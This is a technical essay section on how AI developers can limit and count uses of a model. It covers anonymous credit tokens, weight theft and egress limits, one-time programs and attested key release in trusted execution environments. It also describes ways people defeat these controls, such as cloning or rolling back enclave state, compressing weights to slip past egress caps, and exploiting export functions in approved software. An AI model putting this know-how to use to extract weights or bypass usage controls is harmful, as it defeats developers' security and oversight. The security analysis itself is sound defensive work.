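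A customer can also start two copies of the checker at once. SGX allows this, and both copies can read the same sealed file. If each compares the file with the hardware counter only at startup, each will allow 1,000 scans. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, analysed 72 applications and found 14 vulnerable to such copying, including 3 that used monotonic counters to stop rollback. A checker could prevent this by increasing the hardware counter at every scan and stopping if the value jumps by more than one. Every scan would then depend on the counter's speed and lifespan, and Briongos and colleagues note that SGX has no hardware counters in the cloud.

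### Several servers and sudden crashes

A developer's own servers can accept a token twice even without a hostile administrator. Suppose servers in two cities each have a copy of the spent list and exchange updates every few seconds. A customer who sends the same token to both at once gets two reports. This can even happen on one server if two requests search the list before either adds its entry. Schlesinger and Katz therefore require the server to search the list and record the token in a single database transaction, which no other request can interrupt.

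With several servers, the developer can always send a given serial number to the same server, or divide the allowance so that each city can approve 500 scans. Dividing the allowance removes the need for constant updates, but the hospital might run out of scans in one city while it still has some left in the other.

Some digital cash systems detect double spending after it happens and then identify the cheat. This works offline, but Sarmenta and colleagues object that it fails if the cheat can escape punishment or if the misuse has to be stopped immediately. Later detection suits a customer such as a hospital with a contract and a billing address, but it is a poor substitute for refusing the request when a single use of the model could cause serious harm.

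A crash creates a smaller version of the same problem. If the server runs the model before recording the use, a crash between the two steps gives the hospital a free scan, and a dishonest customer might learn to cause crashes. If it records the use first, the hospital may pay for a report it never receives. It is safer to record the use first, save the finished report under the token's serial number, and return that report if the hospital resends the same scan and token. If the server crashed before finishing the report, it can run that scan again without a second charge.

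A power cut can also interrupt the hardware while it is updating the counter. In the hash-tree design, the customer would then read the counter to find out whether it had increased. But Sarmenta and colleagues warned that the TPM 1.2 specification did not guarantee that an interrupted write would leave either the old value or the new one.

### What counts as one use

Requests are the easiest unit to count, but they are also the easiest to abuse. The hospital could put four chest scans into one image, and a chatbot user could put fifty questions into one message. Limiting the size of each request helps, but the customer will then fill every request to the limit.

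For language models, the developer can count text fragments, which are also called tokens. The developer needs to charge for input as well as generated text, because otherwise a customer could submit a thousand pages, ask for a one-word verdict and be charged only for that word. The server doesn't know in advance how long an answer will be, so Schlesinger and Katz let it reserve the maximum and return what the customer doesn't use. If a request reserves 50 credits and uses 30, the customer gets 20 back.

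The seller can also cheat by overstating how much text the model produced. In a discussion of *ZK API Usage Credits*, Crapis and Buterin's proposal for anonymous payment (described below), a former Hugging Face engineer pointed out that an anonymous customer could not dispute the charge without giving up anonymity. He suggested flat prices for answers of up to 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 fragments, which would leave nothing to misreport. He estimated that customers would pay 20 to 40 per cent more because they would be charged for space they did not use.

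A chip can count clock cycles, and some chip-licensing proposals rely on such counts. But useful work per cycle varies. A customer who processes many scans together can load each weight once for the whole batch and get more reports from the same allowance, while one with slow memory loses cycles when the processor waits for data.

Counting arithmetic operations leaves out idle time. The customer can still prune the model so that each scan needs fewer operations. They can also quantise it and pack several small multiplications into what the counter records as one large one, so the counter would have to weight operations by precision. For billing the hospital, counting requests with a size limit is probably good enough. A regulator trying to limit total computing would prefer to count operations, but would have to revise the allowance as models became more efficient.

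### Limiting use without identifying the user

A spent list on the developer's server can also become a record of who asked what. Blind signatures, which David Chaum proposed for digital payments in 1982, let an issuer sign a token without seeing its serial number. With RSA, the issuer publishes a large number *N* and an exponent *e*, and keeps a matching exponent *d* secret. Leaving out the preparation that a secure version applies to the message, the steps are:

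1. The user's device picks a random serial number *m* and a random number *r*, and sends the issuer *m′* = *m* · *rᵉ* mod *N*.
2. The issuer checks that the user is still within the limit and returns (*m′*)ᵈ, which equals *mᵈ* · *r* mod *N*.
3. The device divides by *r* and obtains *mᵈ*, a valid signature on *m*.
4. Later the device sends *m* and *mᵈ* to the model's server, which checks the signature and adds *m* to the spent list.

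The issuer has seen only *m′*, which could hide any serial number, so it cannot connect the spent token to the user who requested it. If the issuer gives each user 100 tokens a day, it knows that no user can spend more than that day's 100, but it does not know who made which request. Patton (2026) points out in *Late binding with PQ privacy* that even a quantum computer could not undo the blinding, although it could forge new tokens.

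Privacy Pass is a standard for such tokens from the Internet Engineering Task Force. *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocols* defines one version that only a holder of the issuer's private key can check, and another, built on blind RSA, that anyone with the public key can check. A website asks for a token and the browser sends one with its next request, using a format defined in *RFC 9577*.

Apple has used Privacy Pass since 2022 for its Private Access Tokens, which give each user a limited, renewable batch of one-time tokens for websites. Mozilla's *Pact* (2026), a proposal for anonymous credentials on the web, credits them with showing that rate limits can work without tracking people. It objects that they depend on device attestation, which requires the manufacturer to keep overall control of the user's device.

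Apple also uses single-use tokens to control access to language models. Its Private Cloud Compute servers handle AI requests that are too demanding for a phone, and keep the data hidden even from the cloud operator, as *Three Pillars of Private Cloud Compute* (2025) describes. Each request includes a single-use credential made with RSA blind signatures, which lets Apple check on its side that the request is authorised without identifying the user.

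Fetching a separate token for every use is wasteful, so researchers have tried to put the count inside one credential. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies a credential (ARC) that a user can present a fixed number of times without the uses being linkable. The IETF's Privacy Pass group stopped work on ARC on 22 July 2026. According to the notice on *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood, 2026), the group could not find an attractive version whose privacy would survive quantum computers.

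Schlesinger and Katz's credit tokens instead hold a balance that the customer can spend in parts. To spend 50 of 1,000 credits, a customer reveals the token's serial number and proves that the token holds at least 50 credits, without revealing the balance. The server adds the serial number to its spent list and blindly signs a new token for the remaining 950. According to the designers' analysis, a quantum computer could forge these tokens but could not link them to users. Google has a beta implementation, and according to Schlesinger's slides, *Anonymous Credit Tokens*, Cloudflare and Google are exploring the tokens as a way to limit AI agents. The IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for ACT* (2026), a draft that would add the tokens to Privacy Pass, lists private access to AI models among their uses.

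Crapis and Buterin designed their scheme with language models in mind. In their example, a user deposits $100 in a digital currency and makes 500 anonymous queries. The user has a secret key *k* and numbers the queries from *i* = 0. Each query comes with a proof that (*i* + 1) · *C* ≤ *D* + *R*, where *C* is the maximum price of a query, *D* is the deposit and *R* is the total of all refunds so far. If *C* is 20 cents, the $100 deposit covers exactly 500 queries before any refunds.

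To discourage double spending, each query also reveals one point on a secret line, *y* = *k* + *a* · *x*, where *x* is a hash of the message and *a* is a hash of *k* and *i*. One point does not reveal *k*, but if the user spends the same ticket on two different messages, the server has two points and can calculate *a* = (*y*₁ − *y*₂)/(*x*₁ − *x*₂), then *k* = *y*₁ − *a* · *x*₁. Anyone who knows *k* can claim the deposit. Developers have built a demonstration of most of the proposal, but without this penalty.

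The cryptography hides the payment, but the model's server may still recognise the customer. The former Hugging Face engineer noted that answer lengths and response times could link one person's queries, and other commenters said the same of the prompts. Anonymity also makes misuse harder to stop. The IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft on identifying legitimate bots, acknowledges that lists of banned users cannot work with anonymous requests. With credit tokens, the server can refuse to issue the change, so the customer loses their remaining credit but can still buy more. Crapis and Buterin would require a second deposit that the provider can destroy after a violation but cannot keep, so that it has no financial reason to invent violations.

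## Why copying the weights can defeat a counter

Withholding credits can cut off an anonymous customer only while the customer needs the developer's server to run the model. Similarly, every counter described so far works only if users can't run the model without going through it. If an engineer at the hospital obtained the decrypted weights and loaded them on another machine, that machine could process scan 1,001, and the counter would still show 1,000.

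The argument has three premises:

1. A counter limits only the uses that pass through it.
2. Anyone with plaintext weights can run the model without going through the counter.
3. Copying the weights is cheap.

Therefore, one plaintext copy ends the control for everyone who obtains it.

The counter can still be useful after someone copies the weights. A clinic without a copy still needs tokens, and a hospital with a copy may keep paying because it has auditors and a contract. But the developer cannot undo the copying. Shevlane points out that people cannot revoke information once they have shared it, and that recipients can easily pass it on. Cappos, the cybersecurity professor quoted earlier, told CBS News that the safeguards on an open-weight model are "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them.

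### Making a copy unusable

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but whether plaintext weights will run without the counter depends on the hardware and the model. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) proposed processors that would run only code carrying a mathematical proof that it meets a specification. If the specification required a valid token, a stolen model would not run on such a processor.

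This works only if the thief cannot get another suitable processor. Tegmark and Omohundro would therefore require every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the check. Chips already sold would still run the copy, and a small or heavily quantised model may need only a laptop. Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the approved programs would generally not be neural networks, because their workings look too messy to verify. Chips that need a licence to compute are a less ambitious version of the same idea.

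A developer can also lock the model by training it to need a secret key, but the key is a short piece of data that one customer can send to another. The lock helps if the key stays inside hardware or changes with each input, and if the thief cannot remove the lock by further training.

### Making copying harder

A 140-gigabyte model takes about 19 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. That is far less time than training takes, but a thief still has to get the file out of the building.

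Developers can make the weights harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves a data centre, which security engineers call egress limiting. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, whatever method they used. If a model takes up 2 terabytes and a thief can send out 10 gigabytes a day, the theft would take 200 days, during which the developer might notice it.

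Compression weakens this defence. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that attackers could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss if they spent computing power on restoring the model afterwards. The 200 days in the example above would fall to between 2 and 12.5 days. The developer would need a much lower limit to regain the original protection.

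A limit on outgoing data has to leave room for legitimate traffic. A service that sends a billion 2-kilobyte answers a day already sends out 2 terabytes, as much as the whole model in the example. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests lowering the limit by compressing the answers, since text compresses far better than weights. In its most restrictive design, the strongest model would only answer short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text for users.

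Some developers already limit outbound data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that Anthropic does, and recommends that every message leaving an inference server correspond to an incoming request. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) go further in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft. They would keep the weights in isolated "weight enclaves", each inside one building, with a physical cap on outbound bandwidth that should hold even if other defences fail. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted physical media. They acknowledge that this might make training one model across several sites infeasible.

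These measures protect weights in the developer's data centre, but they do little to protect a copy in the hospital's basement, where the hospital controls the network and can remove a disk.

Another option is to split the weights among machines. Large models often run on several processors anyway, each holding some of the layers or a slice of every layer. A thief who breaks into one of eight machines gets an eighth of the model, which doesn't work on its own. But the same administrators usually control all eight machines, and the developer probably keeps a complete file for loading and backup.

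A stronger version uses a random file *R* of the same size as the weights file *W*. One machine stores *R* and another stores *W* ⊕ *R*, where ⊕ compares the two files bit by bit and writes 1 wherever they differ. Neither stored file reveals anything about the weights by itself. But to run the model, the machines have to either recombine the files, which creates a plaintext copy of the weights, or compute jointly on the separate files, which is much slower.

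The developer could also give the hospital most of the layers and keep the last few on its own server. Each scan would then have to pass through that server, which could count it. However, the hospital could no longer use the model offline, and it could try to train replacements for the missing layers from the results it receives. Splitting the model makes theft harder mainly when different people control the parts.

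### Four things a thief might take

How much a theft undermines the counter depends on what the thief takes:

| Stolen item | What the thief can do with it alone | What else unlimited use requires |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights file | Store it | The decryption key |
| Plaintext weights | Run, modify and share the model | Suitable hardware |
| Locked model | Get poor results | The secret key, or a way to remove the lock |
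| Whole machine state, including the counter | Spend the remaining allowance on every copy, if nothing ties it to the original hardware | The ability to restore the saved state |

Encrypting the weights protects the counter only while the key stays secret. A developer could encrypt the model separately for each customer, so that the hospital's key would not open the clinic's file. This limits the damage only partly, because both files contain the same model, and a thief who decrypts either one has plaintext weights that anyone can use. The developer could instead put a different hidden mark in each customer's weights. Brown and colleagues found such forensic watermarks cheap and effective for tracing a stolen model, though tracing does not stop anyone from running it.

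A thief who copies the whole machine state doesn't need to understand the token system to get extra uses. Suppose a hospital has 400 scans left when a contractor copies the disk and memory of its server. Ten copies of the server would provide 4,000 scans, and restoring them to their original copied state (rollback) would provide more. If the counter and the decryption key are in a chip that the contractor did not take, the copies will not start, and the contractor has only an encrypted file. But if the copied memory contained decrypted weights, the contractor can extract them and run them without the counter.

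### How one copy spreads

The film industry faced this problem with DVDs, which were encrypted with the Content Scramble System. Each licensed player contained a key. In 1999 programmers found a key that was poorly hidden in one software player, and published DeCSS, a program that decrypted the films. Studios won a court case in the United States against a magazine that distributed DeCSS, but copies stayed online. The studios could not change the encryption on discs they had already sold.

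AACS, the system for the next generation of discs, let its administrators revoke exposed keys. After hackers published keys in 2007, new discs stopped working with those keys. This protected some films for a time, but could not recall films that people had already decrypted.

Four Microsoft engineers described the general pattern in 2002 in a paper on what they called the darknet. They assumed that some users will get any widely distributed object in a form they can copy, that users will copy it if they find it interesting, and that fast networks connect users. Under those assumptions, copy protection has to stop nearly everyone, because those who get past it can give copies to the others.

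Models differ from films in ways that help the developer. A large model needs expensive processors to run, unlike a film, which plays on any screen. A newer model may also make a stolen one obsolete within a year, whereas films keep their appeal for decades. And a developer with a few dozen hospital customers has far fewer potential leakers than a film studio.

The clearest case involving a language model is LLaMA, which Meta announced in February 2023 in sizes of up to 65 billion weights. Meta gave the files to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, somebody posted a link on the message board 4chan to a complete download. Within days, a programmer released software that ran a 4-bit version on a laptop, and researchers at Stanford University published an instruction-following version of the smallest model. Meta sent takedown requests but could not retrieve the files. In July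 it released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download under a licence.

Meta gave approved researchers LLaMA's weights in plaintext and relied on its terms of use, so there was no use-counter to defeat. The case is good evidence of how quickly a plaintext copy spreads, but we can learn little from it about how hard it is to obtain one from a protected system.

Bengio and colleagues found no publicly confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights as of December 2025, and none appears to have been confirmed since. The reported incidents involve other things. In April 2026 Davies (2026) reported that unauthorised users had reached Mythos, an Anthropic model the company considered too dangerous for general release, through an outside vendor. Anthropic could cut off this access, and the report does not mention stolen weights. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI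 Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes the accidental publication of 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, a programming tool Anthropic built around its model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale, which copies abilities without the weights.

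This record is only weak evidence that weights are safe, because a state that steals a model for its own use, unlike a leaker who posts one online, has strong reasons to keep the theft secret.

### One-time programs

In the 2008 paper *One-Time Programs*, the cryptographers Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum studied a more general form of the copying problem by asking whether a seller could supply a program that works exactly once. Such a program for a function *f* would let its holder compute *f*(*x*) for one input *x* of their choice, and no efficient attacker could learn more about *f* than that one pair reveals. Software alone cannot do this, even with encryption or other computational techniques, because the holder can copy the program before using it and run the copy on a second input.

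Goldwasser and colleagues showed that very simple hardware would be enough. Their one-time memory holds two keys, *k*₀ and *k*₁. The device releases whichever key the user asks for, and the other is lost for good. It does no other computation. It needs one tamper-proof bit that records whether it has been used, and it must not leak the key the user did not choose.

These memories can make any program one-time:

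1. The seller converts the program into a circuit of simple logic gates that work on bits.
2. The seller "garbles" the circuit with a method invented by Andrew Yao. Each bit of the input gets two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and the seller encrypts the gates so that one key per input bit is enough to compute the output for that input only.
3. The seller puts each pair of keys into its own one-time memory.
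4. The user requests the key for each bit of the chosen input and evaluates the circuit.

The user can copy the garbled circuit freely. Running it on a second input would take keys that the memories have already destroyed. (The full design also hides a random bit in each memory to mask the output, because otherwise the security proof fails against a user who chooses the input after studying the circuit.)

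The formal result requires only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. For inputs of *n* bits, the program needs *n* one-time memories. Its size is roughly proportional to the original program's worst-case running time, times a factor that depends on key length.

In principle, this covers neural networks, since any of them can be written as a circuit, but large ones are far too big for it to be practical. A chest scan of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels at 8 bits per pixel would use about 8.4 million one-time memories. Suppose the model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, each multiplication takes about 100 gates, and each garbled gate takes 32 bytes. One pass through the network would then require over 200 terabytes, compared with 70 gigabytes for the weights. A language model makes one such pass for every text fragment it writes, and the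 hospital would need new circuits and memories for every scan.

Goldwasser and colleagues compared this with an older proposal by Goldreich and Ostrovsky, in which a shielded processor decrypts and runs the entire program. With a counter added, the package stays small, but the secure hardware has to do all the computation. They showed that a program that was both small and needed little computation from secure hardware would solve a major open problem about computing jointly on private data. Craig Gentry removed that barrier in principle in 2009 with fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data but is very slow. For large models, the shielded processor is the more practical design, and trusted execution environments follow the same approach.

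One-time memories never became a product. Matthew Green wrote in his blog post *One-Time Programs* (2022) that the hardware required "does not actually exist". *One-Time Programs from Commodity Hardware* (Eldridge, Goel, Green and colleagues, 2022) investigates a substitute called a counter lockbox, which protects an encryption key with a password and allows only a limited number of wrong guesses. Phones and cloud services already contain such hardware. Cheaper memories would not shrink a garbled circuit, however. *One Time Programs with Limited Memory* (Durnoga, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2015) avoids special memories by assuming limits on the device's total memory and on how much data can leak from it. A hospital that owns the server and can copy its disk would break the assumption about leakage.

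### Quantum one-time programs

Quantum information is not enough to enforce a use limit, even though nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state and measuring one usually changes it. Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila (2012) showed why in *Quantum one-time programs*. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, measuring that output hardly disturbs the quantum state. The user can record the answer, run the computation backwards to recover the original state, and start again with another input.

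Broadbent and colleagues showed that a classical function has no quantum one-time program without special hardware, even with computational assumptions, unless it is what they call unlockable. Suppose the seller has a secret *a*, the user supplies *b*, and the program returns *f*(*a*, *b*). The function is unlockable if some input *b*₀ gives an answer from which the user can work out *f*(*a*, *b*) for every other *b*. Addition is an example, because *f*(*a*, 0) = *a* reveals the secret. Unlockable functions have one-time programs only in a trivial sense, since one permitted use can reveal all the other outputs. With one-time memories, Broadbent and colleagues could build one-time programs for quantum computations too.

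The impossibility result would apply to a large neural network that always picks its most likely answer, unless a single report revealed how the model would answer every other scan. In practice, the attack requires a very good quantum computer. *Information Theoretic One-Time Programs from Geometrically Local QNC0 Adversaries* (2025) notes that noise in the reversal would prevent the attacker from recovering the program. A seller relying on that noise could lose this protection as quantum computers improve.

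*Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (2025) combines quantum states with trusted hardware that keeps no record of past uses. The hardware alone could not prevent replay, but with the quantum states it can act as a one-time memory, provided that the attacker can send it only non-quantum queries.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and randomness allows more functions to have one-time programs. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2024) constructs them, under a weaker definition of security, for all functions *f*(*x*, *r*) where the user chooses *x* but not the random value *r*. The construction assumes that users can run a certain program only as a black box and cannot inspect its code. Without that assumption, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions with highly random outputs have no secure one-time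 program. Even with the black-box assumption, the one-time program for one class of random-looking functions leaks the whole function.

In *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (2024), Gunn and Movassagh independently proposed nearly the same construction and explicitly included generative AI. The seller publishes the model inside an obfuscated program, which people can run but not understand. The user also receives a small quantum token and measures it to sign one input, which leaves the token unable to sign another. The program checks the signature, then derives the model's random choices from a hash of the input and the signature. The seller can let anyone copy the program because it does nothing without a token. The token's size does not depend on the model's, so a small quantum device could be enough for the quantum part.

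The proof requires every input to have many possible outputs. The measure is min-entropy, *τ*, defined so that the most likely output has a probability of 2^−*τ*. The central lemma limits the advantage of an attacker who makes *q* queries to the order of *q*³ · 2^−*τ*. If *τ* is 128 and the attacker makes a billion queries, this limit is about 2^−38. A model that only answers "tumour" or "no tumour" has a *τ* of at most 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. A model that writes free text may have a higher *τ* on difficult scans, but if it nearly always describes healthy lungs with the same sentence, scans of healthy lungs don't meet the requirement.

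*Query-Limited RAM Programs and their Applications* (Liu, Raizes and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the counter the developer wants for an allowance of 1,000 scans, and uses paid access to a powerful AI model as a motivating example. Its quantum program runs on the user's machine for up to *k* steps, remembers its state between them, and prevents the user from restoring an earlier state or continuing from the same state twice. The token's size grows only with a power of the logarithm of *k*, so a token for a million uses is little larger than one for a thousand.

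Liu and colleagues proved this only in a model where everyone treats certain programs as black boxes, and they leave constructions without that assumption to future work. Obfuscation could replace the black boxes, but nobody has a practical way to obfuscate a network with billions of weights. The hospital would also have to keep a quantum state intact on site until it had used its last scan.

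## Releasing a decryption key only to approved hardware and software

Quantum one-time programs remain theoretical, so a developer who lets the hospital run the model on its own premises has to rely on a shielded processor. The usual method is attested key release. The developer sends the hospital the encrypted weights and gives the decryption key to a service called a key broker. The broker releases the key only to a trusted execution environment (TEE) that has proved what software it is running.

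Companies already sell this kind of protection. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists two partnerships that use its hardware to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises, one between Dell and SpaceXAI, and one between the voice-AI company Deepgram and the security firm Fortanix. In October 2026 the cloud company CoreWeave announced plans to offer the next generation of this hardware, which uses NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

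### What the hardware signs

The SGX enclaves described earlier protect a single program. Large models more often run in a confidential virtual machine, which holds a whole operating system and its programs in memory that the processor encrypts. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

The model does most of its arithmetic on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes NVIDIA's method. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its traffic with the main processor (CPU). GPUs working together also encrypt the data they send one another.

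When the virtual machine starts, the CPU computes a hash, called a measurement, of the software it loads. The CPU can then sign a report that contains the measurement, the version of its own firmware, and a short field that software inside the virtual machine may fill in. The manufacturer certifies the key that signs this report. The GPU signs a separate report with its own private key. NVIDIA says it fuses this key into the chip during manufacture and never exposes it to software.

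A GPU report alone would not be enough to justify releasing the model's key, because it could show that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode but not which program on the CPU is about to receive the key. Intel considers joint attestation of the CPU and GPU more secure because the GPU relies on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data that passes between them.

After the sale, the broker also depends on the manufacturers to tell it which firmware measurements are good and which certificates are still valid. NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* describes a way for customers to check GPU evidence on their own machines, but even this method gets both kinds of information from NVIDIA's online services. Outsiders also have trouble examining the design of NVIDIA's system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct it from scattered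 documents and experiments because NVIDIA had not published full specifications.

### The Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for attested key release. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it as a developer preview with a Python software kit and a public test suite.

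The manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights and sets the conditions for unlocking them. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, writes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the builder, who supplies the model, and the custodian, who runs the key broker, both sign it. The conditions include the measurements of approved serving software and the hardware evidence the broker requires. The manifest works much like an authorisation token with two issuers, bound to a model and the software that may run it.

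The broker stores the identity of the manifest it has agreed to accept, so the hospital cannot substitute one that approves its own software.

In outline, the exchange runs as follows:

1. The hospital starts the serving software in a confidential virtual machine, and the CPU measures it.
2. The software asks the broker for the model's key. The broker replies with a single-use challenge, the nonce *n*.
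3. Inside the virtual machine, the software generates a temporary pair of transport keys, *pk′* and *sk′*. The CPU signs a report containing the measurement and a hash of *n* and *pk′*. If the manifest requires GPU evidence, the GPU signs a report tied to the same challenge.
4. The broker checks the signatures, follows the certificates back to the manufacturers' root keys, and confirms that nobody has revoked them.
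5. The broker recomputes the hash of *n* and *pk′*, which shows that the report is fresh and belongs to this transport key. It then looks for the measurement in the manifest.
6. If every check succeeds, the broker encrypts the model's key *K* with *pk′* and sends the result. The software recovers *K* with *sk′*, which has never left the virtual machine, then decrypts the weights and starts accepting scans.

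NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out nearly the same exchange for the company's customers. The verifier it describes also rejects a machine whose owner has switched off a security feature.

Security also depends on where the broker runs. In NVIDIA's design, the developer loads the keys and the release policy into a key-management system on the customer's premises. If the hospital's administrators controlled that system, they could change the policy or perhaps read *K* directly. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* puts the broker in a separate confidential virtual machine. The developer could also run the broker on its own servers, but the hospital would then need a network connection whenever it restarted the model.

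### What OPAQUE has tested

Siddique tried the public example with version 0.28.2 of the software kit. The broker released a key when the request contained the approved measurement, and refused when he changed the measurement to represent modified software. But the example uses made-up attestation evidence and releases only a placeholder key. Help Net Security notes that the broker and the protected workload run in the same ordinary Python process.

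The test suite has 91 cases, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. They cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, the rules for software that holds one, and the lineage of derived models. OPAQUE's reference software passed all of them. The tests use synthetic certificate roots instead of the manufacturers' real ones, and they do not cryptographically verify GPU evidence. Siddique calls the result a self-test, not an independent certification. The result is useful evidence that the code follows its own rules, and other programmers can run the suite on their own versions, but the tests cannot show that the protection works on a real chip.

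OPAQUE separately reports running the exchange on real hardware: an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud. This is better evidence that the protocol works with genuine attestation. However, the AMD and Intel machines were in cloud data centres, so those runs provide little evidence about settings where the customer owns the server and can open it. OPAQUE also reports that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps a developer check that the published code matches the program it receives, but doesn't show whether the hardware protects secrets.

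### From one check at loading to a count of every scan

Key release normally happens once, when the software starts. NVIDIA notes that attestation therefore adds no delay to individual requests. However, the key exchange can't by itself enforce the hospital's limit of 1,000 scans, because it doesn't track how many scans the software runs after decrypting the weights.

WCM also requires the software to renew its authorisation at a set interval, and to stop serving and wipe the key if it fails to renew. NVIDIA FLARE's *Confidential Computing* describes a comparable rule for a system that trains models jointly at several sites. Participants keep checking one another's attestation tokens, and the system shuts down if a check fails.

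Siddique warns that developers still have to connect WCM's renewal rule to the program that serves the model, and to a suitable clock. The software would also have to erase the decrypted weights or stop using them when authorisation expires. Changing a variable from "authorised" to "expired" does not remove them from memory, and the software no longer needs *K* once it has loaded the weights.

Renewal limits time, and a hospital that renews punctually could run any number of scans in between.

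| Check | When it happens | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Key release | When the software starts | Which software and hardware can open the model |
| Renewal | At a set interval | How long the model runs without fresh approval |
| Use-counter | At every scan | How many scans the hospital can run |

The developer has to build the use-counter into the serving software, on the only route by which a scan can reach the model. The manifest should list only the measurements of versions that contain the counter. If the hospital removes the counter, the measurement changes and the broker withholds the key.

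The count also has to survive a restart. A TEE can store it on the hospital's disk, but then it needs one of the rollback defences described earlier. If the hospital has a network connection, a simpler design leaves the main balance with the broker:

1. The broker deducts 50 scans from the hospital's balance of 1,000 and sends the key with an allowance of 50.
2. The software deducts one scan from that allowance before each use and stops at zero.
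3. To continue, the software sends a new request, and the broker deducts another 50 and signs a permission tied to a fresh nonce.
4. If the server restarts, the remaining allowance disappears along with the key, and the software has to ask for both again.

Here the hospital's disk holds no balance, so the hospital cannot regain used scans by restoring an old backup. Starting a second copy of the software does not provide extra scans either, because the broker deducts another 50 for that copy. The hospital could lose up to 50 scans it has paid for in a crash, although the developer could refund some of them. The count between requests is safe only if the hospital cannot restore an earlier version of the virtual machine's memory. Asad and Grunseid list detecting such replays among the properties the hardware is meant to provide.

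The counter can be fast because it is a number in protected memory. To run all 1,000 scans offline, a hospital would still need one of the rollback defences. In both designs, the software inside the TEE has the plaintext weights and could run another scan after reaching the limit. It stops because the developer programmed it to, so the limit depends on the TEE preventing the hospital from extracting the weights or changing the software.

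### The cost in speed

NVIDIA reports that its Blackwell GPUs reach up to 98 per cent of their unprotected performance in confidential mode. In the company's tests of Qwen 3.5, a model with 397 billion weights, confidential mode reduced throughput by between 1.0 and 7.5 per cent across 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests. The loss exceeded 2 per cent in 12 of the 14, so the 98 per cent figure is close to the best case. The average loss was about 5 per cent with prompts of 1,024 text fragments and about 3 per cent with prompts of 8,192.

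Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, found similar slowdowns on a server with eight Blackwell GPUs. They ran the same models with protection on and off and changed nothing else. A model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5 per cent of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3 per cent on eight. Training on eight GPUs slowed more, by 10 to 13 per cent.

They also found losses of 30 to 40 per cent with standard serving software. The arithmetic on the GPU was no slower, but the CPU took about 12 microseconds longer to submit each job to it. In a test program that submitted 181 small jobs for every step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long. When the program recorded the jobs in advance and submitted them together, the ratio fell to 1.04. Encrypting traffic between GPUs causes a second delay, which is harder to remove because it grows with the amount of data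 they exchange.

Both companies sell confidential computing, but their figures agree fairly well, and Asad and Grunseid published the unfavourable results as well as the good ones. A hospital that configures its server properly would hardly notice the difference. The measurements exclude attestation and startup time, and Asad and Grunseid assumed the hardware was secure.

### Approved software that lets the weights out

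A measurement identifies software but does not show that it is safe. Suppose the approved serving program has a maintenance command that saves a copy of the model to disk. The hospital starts the program, passes every check, receives the key, and then runs the command. Siddique writes that an attested application with an approved export function "still has that function". A programming error that lets a specially written request read the program's memory would also expose the model.

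NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable inference code and a compromised key-release administrator among the threats that its protection does not cover. The developer therefore has to remove every route the weights could leave by. The sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* disables remote login and provides no administrator command line. These restrictions also make faults harder to repair, because the developer's engineers lose the same tools as the hospital's.

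The measurement may also leave out software that matters. Confidential AI describes this problem in its own system, where one TEE covers a whole server and the hardware measures only the software present at launch. Programs that start later, in separate packages called containers, do not appear in the report. Two containers on the server would present the same attestation, so either could fetch a key intended for the other. The company had to add a way for each container to prove its identity, covering both its code and its startup settings, because a setting could turn on a debugging feature that exports data.

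A small serving program is easier to check than a general-purpose one. But customers will ask for features such as fine-tuning or loading adapters, and each one adds code for the developer to review. The developer must also remove vulnerable versions from the manifest after finding a flaw, or the hospital could keep starting them.

The hospital also has reason to inspect the software, since a developer could supply a program that sends patients' scans to the developer's servers. NVIDIA's protection does not cover a malicious software image from the model provider. The hospital can reduce this risk by controlling the server's network connections, or by asking an auditor to review the code and confirm its measurement.

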